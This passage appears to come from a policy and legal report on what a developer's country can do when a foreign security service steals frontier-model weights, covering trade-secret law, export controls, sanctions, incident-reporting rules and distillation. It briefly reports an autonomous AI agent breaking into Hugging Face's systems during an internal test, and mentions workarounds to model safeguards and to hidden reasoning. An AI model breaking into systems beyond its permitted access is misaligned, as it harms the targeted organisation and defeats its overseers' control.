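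The known cases are a poor sample of what security services do, because they include only those that somebody found and published. Anthropic and OpenAI can see misuse of their own models, so their reports describe many hosted accounts and few private copies. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated groups may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid this monitoring. The larger number of reports about hosted models therefore does not show that security services prefer them.

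Careless users are also easier to catch than disciplined intelligence officers, who would reveal much less. According to Anthropic, the staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude. One user in China disclosed being an information security officer for the state.

The countries in the sample are also unrepresentative because Anthropic's reports are about users who break its rules. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Iran, so any use there breaks those rules. An allied service with a contract that allowed intelligence work would not appear in the reports, even if it kept its use secret from its own public. The absence of such services is not evidence that they use foreign models less.

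Developers also have an interest in appearing vigilant, and American companies may benefit when governments see their Chinese competitors as a threat. Outsiders usually cannot check the account data behind an attribution. Still, Anthropic admits that its safeguards failed in several cases and that its ban did not stop the Malian platform. These admissions make its reporting more credible, because a company writing only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left them out.

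Even when defenders detect an attack, the public may learn which model was involved only from the model's owner. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to LawAI, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one unreleased, had caused the incident during an internal test. A security service running a stolen model would have good reason not to disclose a similar accident.

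Most of the discoveries above depended on evidence that a stolen copy would not produce. The developer would receive no requests to examine, and the service would not publish a paper about its work. An insider could still talk to a journalist, as *The Guardian*'s sources did in the Microsoft case. The developer might also find traces of the break-in, which is probably the most likely way the theft would become known outside State B.

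## What the law of the developer's country can do after a theft

State A has the clearest legal complaint in the example, because State B's service broke into a company on State A's territory. State A can prosecute the thieves, freeze their assets and restrict trade with anyone who helped them. It can also give orders to the company that lost the model. But it can't make State B's service open its servers to inspection, so it could punish the theft without learning what the service does with the copy.

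Many leading developers are American, so most of the law below is that of the United States.

### Theft of trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of an unreleased model fit this definition well, unlike those of an open-weight model. The measures need not stop every attacker, so a successful hack by a foreign state does not by itself prove that the company protected its weights inadequately, though a defendant might argue that it does.

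The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal or copy a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. An individual can go to prison for up to 15 years. The benefit does not have to be commercial, so the Act covers a service that wants the model only for reading intercepted messages. The Act also makes it a crime to receive or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen. On paper, this could include an engineer in State B who took no part in the break-in and only maintains the servers.

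The Act applies to conduct abroad if somebody did something in the United States to further the offence, such as copying files from an American server. In 2024 a US appeals court applied the same rule to a civil claim by Motorola against the Chinese radio maker Hytera. Motorola could recover money for Hytera's sales in other countries because Hytera had promoted the products at American trade shows. Trade-secret law can therefore cover the use of a stolen secret abroad as well as the theft. However, Hytera had business in the United States that a court could act against, and an intelligence service usually has none.

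The Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies, so it does not treat American and foreign espionage alike. In 2015 the United States and China agreed on a narrower limit, each promising not to steal trade secrets by hacking to give companies a commercial advantage. A service that used the copied model only for intelligence work could claim to have kept such a promise.

### Making a law and enforcing it abroad

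International law gives states much more freedom to make laws about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the 1927 *Lotus* case. The developer's country may make it a crime for a foreigner in another country to possess stolen weights, but its police need that country's consent to arrest the suspect or seize the server there.

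State A can ask State B for evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty. These treaties normally let a government refuse a request that would harm its security, and State B would almost certainly refuse a request about its own intelligence service.

Prosecutors can still charge foreign officers and wait for them to travel. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them appears to have stood trial. But in 2018 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, travelled to Belgium to meet an engineer from GE Aviation. Belgium arrested him and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for plotting to steal trade secrets. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. A trial like his can reveal how a service obtained a secret, but it doesn't give the court access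 to the service's computers.

Immunity is a further obstacle, because courts in one country generally can't hear civil claims against another state unless an exception applies. When the American businessman Elliott Broidy sued Qatar for allegedly hacking his computers and taking trade secrets, a US appeals court held in 2020 that Qatar was immune. The court did not accept that the alleged hacking fell under the exception for commercial activity. British law has an exception for injury and for damage to tangible property caused by an act in the UK, but copying a file causes neither.

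Officials have less immunity than states. Diplomats are immune from prosecution in the country where they are accredited, and presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are immune in foreign courts while in office. Other officials can claim immunity for official acts, but states disagree about whether this covers spies, and Xu was prosecuted despite his rank.

A private contractor that helped with the break-in would be easier to sue. In 2021 a US appeals court refused immunity to NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware, in a case brought by WhatsApp. An American court can order such a contractor to hand over documents, which might describe how its government customer uses a product. But *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO to stop them reaching the American court. State B could likewise seize documents from a contractor that had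 installed the copied weights.

### Export controls and the order against Anthropic

Export controls apply to transfers, such as sending software or technical information to another country. American rules also cover the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes model weights as the clearest fit for these controls, because the weights are the technology itself.

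Weights no longer have their own entry on the American control list. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Biden administration had planned one, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Other rules require a licence because of who will receive the technology, including one that covers military-intelligence uses in specified countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. If State B were an American ally, sending it unlisted weights might not need a licence.

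American rules also forbid people to store or use a controlled item if they know it was exported illegally. Like the ban on possessing a stolen trade secret, this rule can formally apply to State B's service, but it matters most to companies that want to keep buying American technology.

The closest thing to an inspection in this system is an end-use check, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is using the goods as promised. These visits require the host government's cooperation and a sale to follow up, but the service in the example bought nothing. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since officials monitor goods by tracking serial numbers. A copied file has no serial number, and the service can make unlimited copies of it.

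Controls on chips might restrict State B more than controls on weights would. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than developing a new one, and a security service could have priority for the chips its country already has.

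A government has much more power over its own developers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order did not explain the security concern in detail, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

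Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, calls this order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Its legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review points out that a customer who sends a prompt never sees the weights or the source code, so giving customers access might not count as releasing the technology. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little need to do if the controls already covered such access. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. Commerce later eased it, according to Tech Policy Press.

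The order cited the rule on military-intelligence uses, though the letter did not identify any such use. The rule is meant to stop users such as Chinese or Russian military-intelligence services. If one of them had already copied the weights of Fable 5, the order would not have stopped it from using that copy, even though Anthropic's paying customers would have lost access to the model.

### Sanctions on people and companies

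A country can impose sanctions on named people and organisations, freezing their assets, refusing them visas and forbidding its own citizens and companies to deal with them. An American statute signed in January 2023 requires the president to identify, and normally to sanction, foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. Because the statute covers those who benefit, it could apply to a company in State B that received the model from the service.

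A government can also sanction a foreign intelligence service. In December 2016 the United States sanctioned two Russian services, the GRU and the FSB, over interference in the presidential election, but both still operate. An agency that is funded by its own government and keeps few assets abroad can withstand sanctions more easily than a company that needs foreign banks and customers.

Sanctions could deprive the service of some things that make the copy useful. According to the Harvard Law Review, American sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud-based services, so State A might be able to stop its companies from renting computers to State B's service. But the service in the example has its own computers and doesn't need to rent them. State A also needs to know which service to sanction, and a sanctioned service has no duty to report how it uses the model.

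### Duties to report stolen weights

State A can't respond to a theft it doesn't know about. Many companies would probably report a theft voluntarily to the police or a counter-intelligence agency, but some might prefer to keep quiet. Laws on advanced AI have begun to require reports of serious incidents, although the two American laws below cover the theft of weights only if somebody is hurt.

| Rule | Trigger for stolen weights | Deadline | Recipient |
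|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Exfiltration, whether or not anyone is hurt | Five days after the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that the incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

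The EU code fits the example best. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines exfiltration as access to a model's weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. A company must also report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that this has happened. The initial report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

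However, the code is voluntary, and only companies that sign it make this commitment. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident centres on harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, so a company that had not signed the code could argue that a quiet theft did not qualify. The law firm Latham & Watkins also found the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but its purpose is to help companies comply with duties that the Act places on providers who supply models in the EU. If State A's company never meant to sell an unreleased model there, it might decide that it had nothing to report.

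California's law covers unreleased models more clearly, because it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above a certain computing threshold. But AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, shows that the theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". There are other triggers, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, but the three tasks in the example would probably meet none of them. If the model marked a dissident's message and State B's police then beat the dissident, the theft would arguably have resulted in bodily injury, but the company in California would have no way of knowing.

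New York's reporting rule was originally broader. According to the National Law Review, the version that the governor signed in December 2025 required companies to report a theft of weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued that a foreign service's possession of a powerful model met that test. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment in March 2026 brought key definitions closer to California's, and the final trigger for reporting a theft is death or bodily injury. Both states also require a company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

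A company listed on an American stock exchange might have to tell investors about the theft. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring such companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The theft of a leading model by a foreign service is an obvious case for a delay.

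Most of these reports stay confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, though its officials may pass them to the federal government. From 2027 it will publish only anonymised totals. The company can report the break-in but not what the service does with the copy. The recipients can question the company, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but nobody has to answer questions on behalf of the thief.

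### Distillation

Distillation differs from stealing weights in law as well as in technique, though American officials often discuss the two together. Distillation takes a model's answers, not its weights, which makes a trade secret claim harder. The developer sells those answers to customers, so an ordinary answer is hardly secret, and American law expressly permits reverse engineering. The developer has a stronger argument if the distiller used deception to extract the model's hidden reasoning, or lied about who it was, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. The clearest complaint is breach of contract, and the September 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI likewise described the Chinese companies as violating terms of use.

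During 2026 the American government responded mainly with accusations, warnings and help for developers:

- In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) recalls. In June, NSPM-11 told agencies to help companies protect their models from it.
- In July the United States threatened sanctions over AI, and China told it to stop politicising trade and technology, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).
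- The September advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of their campaigns. It advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson, quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The technique is common, but that does not answer the complaint about fake accounts and violated terms of service.

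Some in Washington wanted to put the companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the companies had not been listed and that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Developers have meanwhile changed their products. For example, Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

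If State B's service used an imitation that a local company had distilled, State A would have an even weaker case against the service, because the service would have no stolen weights and might have broken no contract. State A could cut off the company's access to chips or hosted models, but the service could still run the imitation.

### What State A's intelligence agencies might discover

State A's intelligence agencies are more likely than any regulator to find the copy. They can intercept State B's communications, recruit one of its engineers or break into its network. The distillation advisory shows how much such agencies can learn about foreign AI work. It lists which American models each Chinese company used, for what purposes and in roughly which months, though some of this information may have come from the American developers' own records.

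There is also a precedent for watching a foreign service at work. Dutch journalists reported in January 2018 that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014. The Dutch could see the group's members through a security camera, and they warned the Americans about attacks in progress. An agency with similar access to State B's service might well recognise a stolen model.

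This is a serious objection to the idea that nobody outside State B would ever know, but the agency would meet only the test of knowledge. It could not order the service to test the model for mistranslations, delete a wrongly marked message or stop using the copy. It could try to sabotage the copy, but that would be another covert operation, not enforcement of rules. An agency in State A would also want to know whether State B was using the model against State A, and might take little interest in whether the fraud case was fair to the suspect.

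The agency would probably also keep its discovery secret. If it published the discovery, State B would learn that someone had access to its network and would look for the source. The public learned of the Dutch operation from journalists, about four years after it began. State A might not even tell the company it had found the copy if too many employees would hear about it.

Governments sometimes decide to go public despite the drawbacks, as the United States did with the indictments of 2014 and the distillation advisory. If State A announced that State B's security service was running a stolen model, a parliamentary committee or inspector in State B would then have a reason to ask about it. The service could dismiss the claim as hostile propaganda, and State A would be reluctant to show its evidence.
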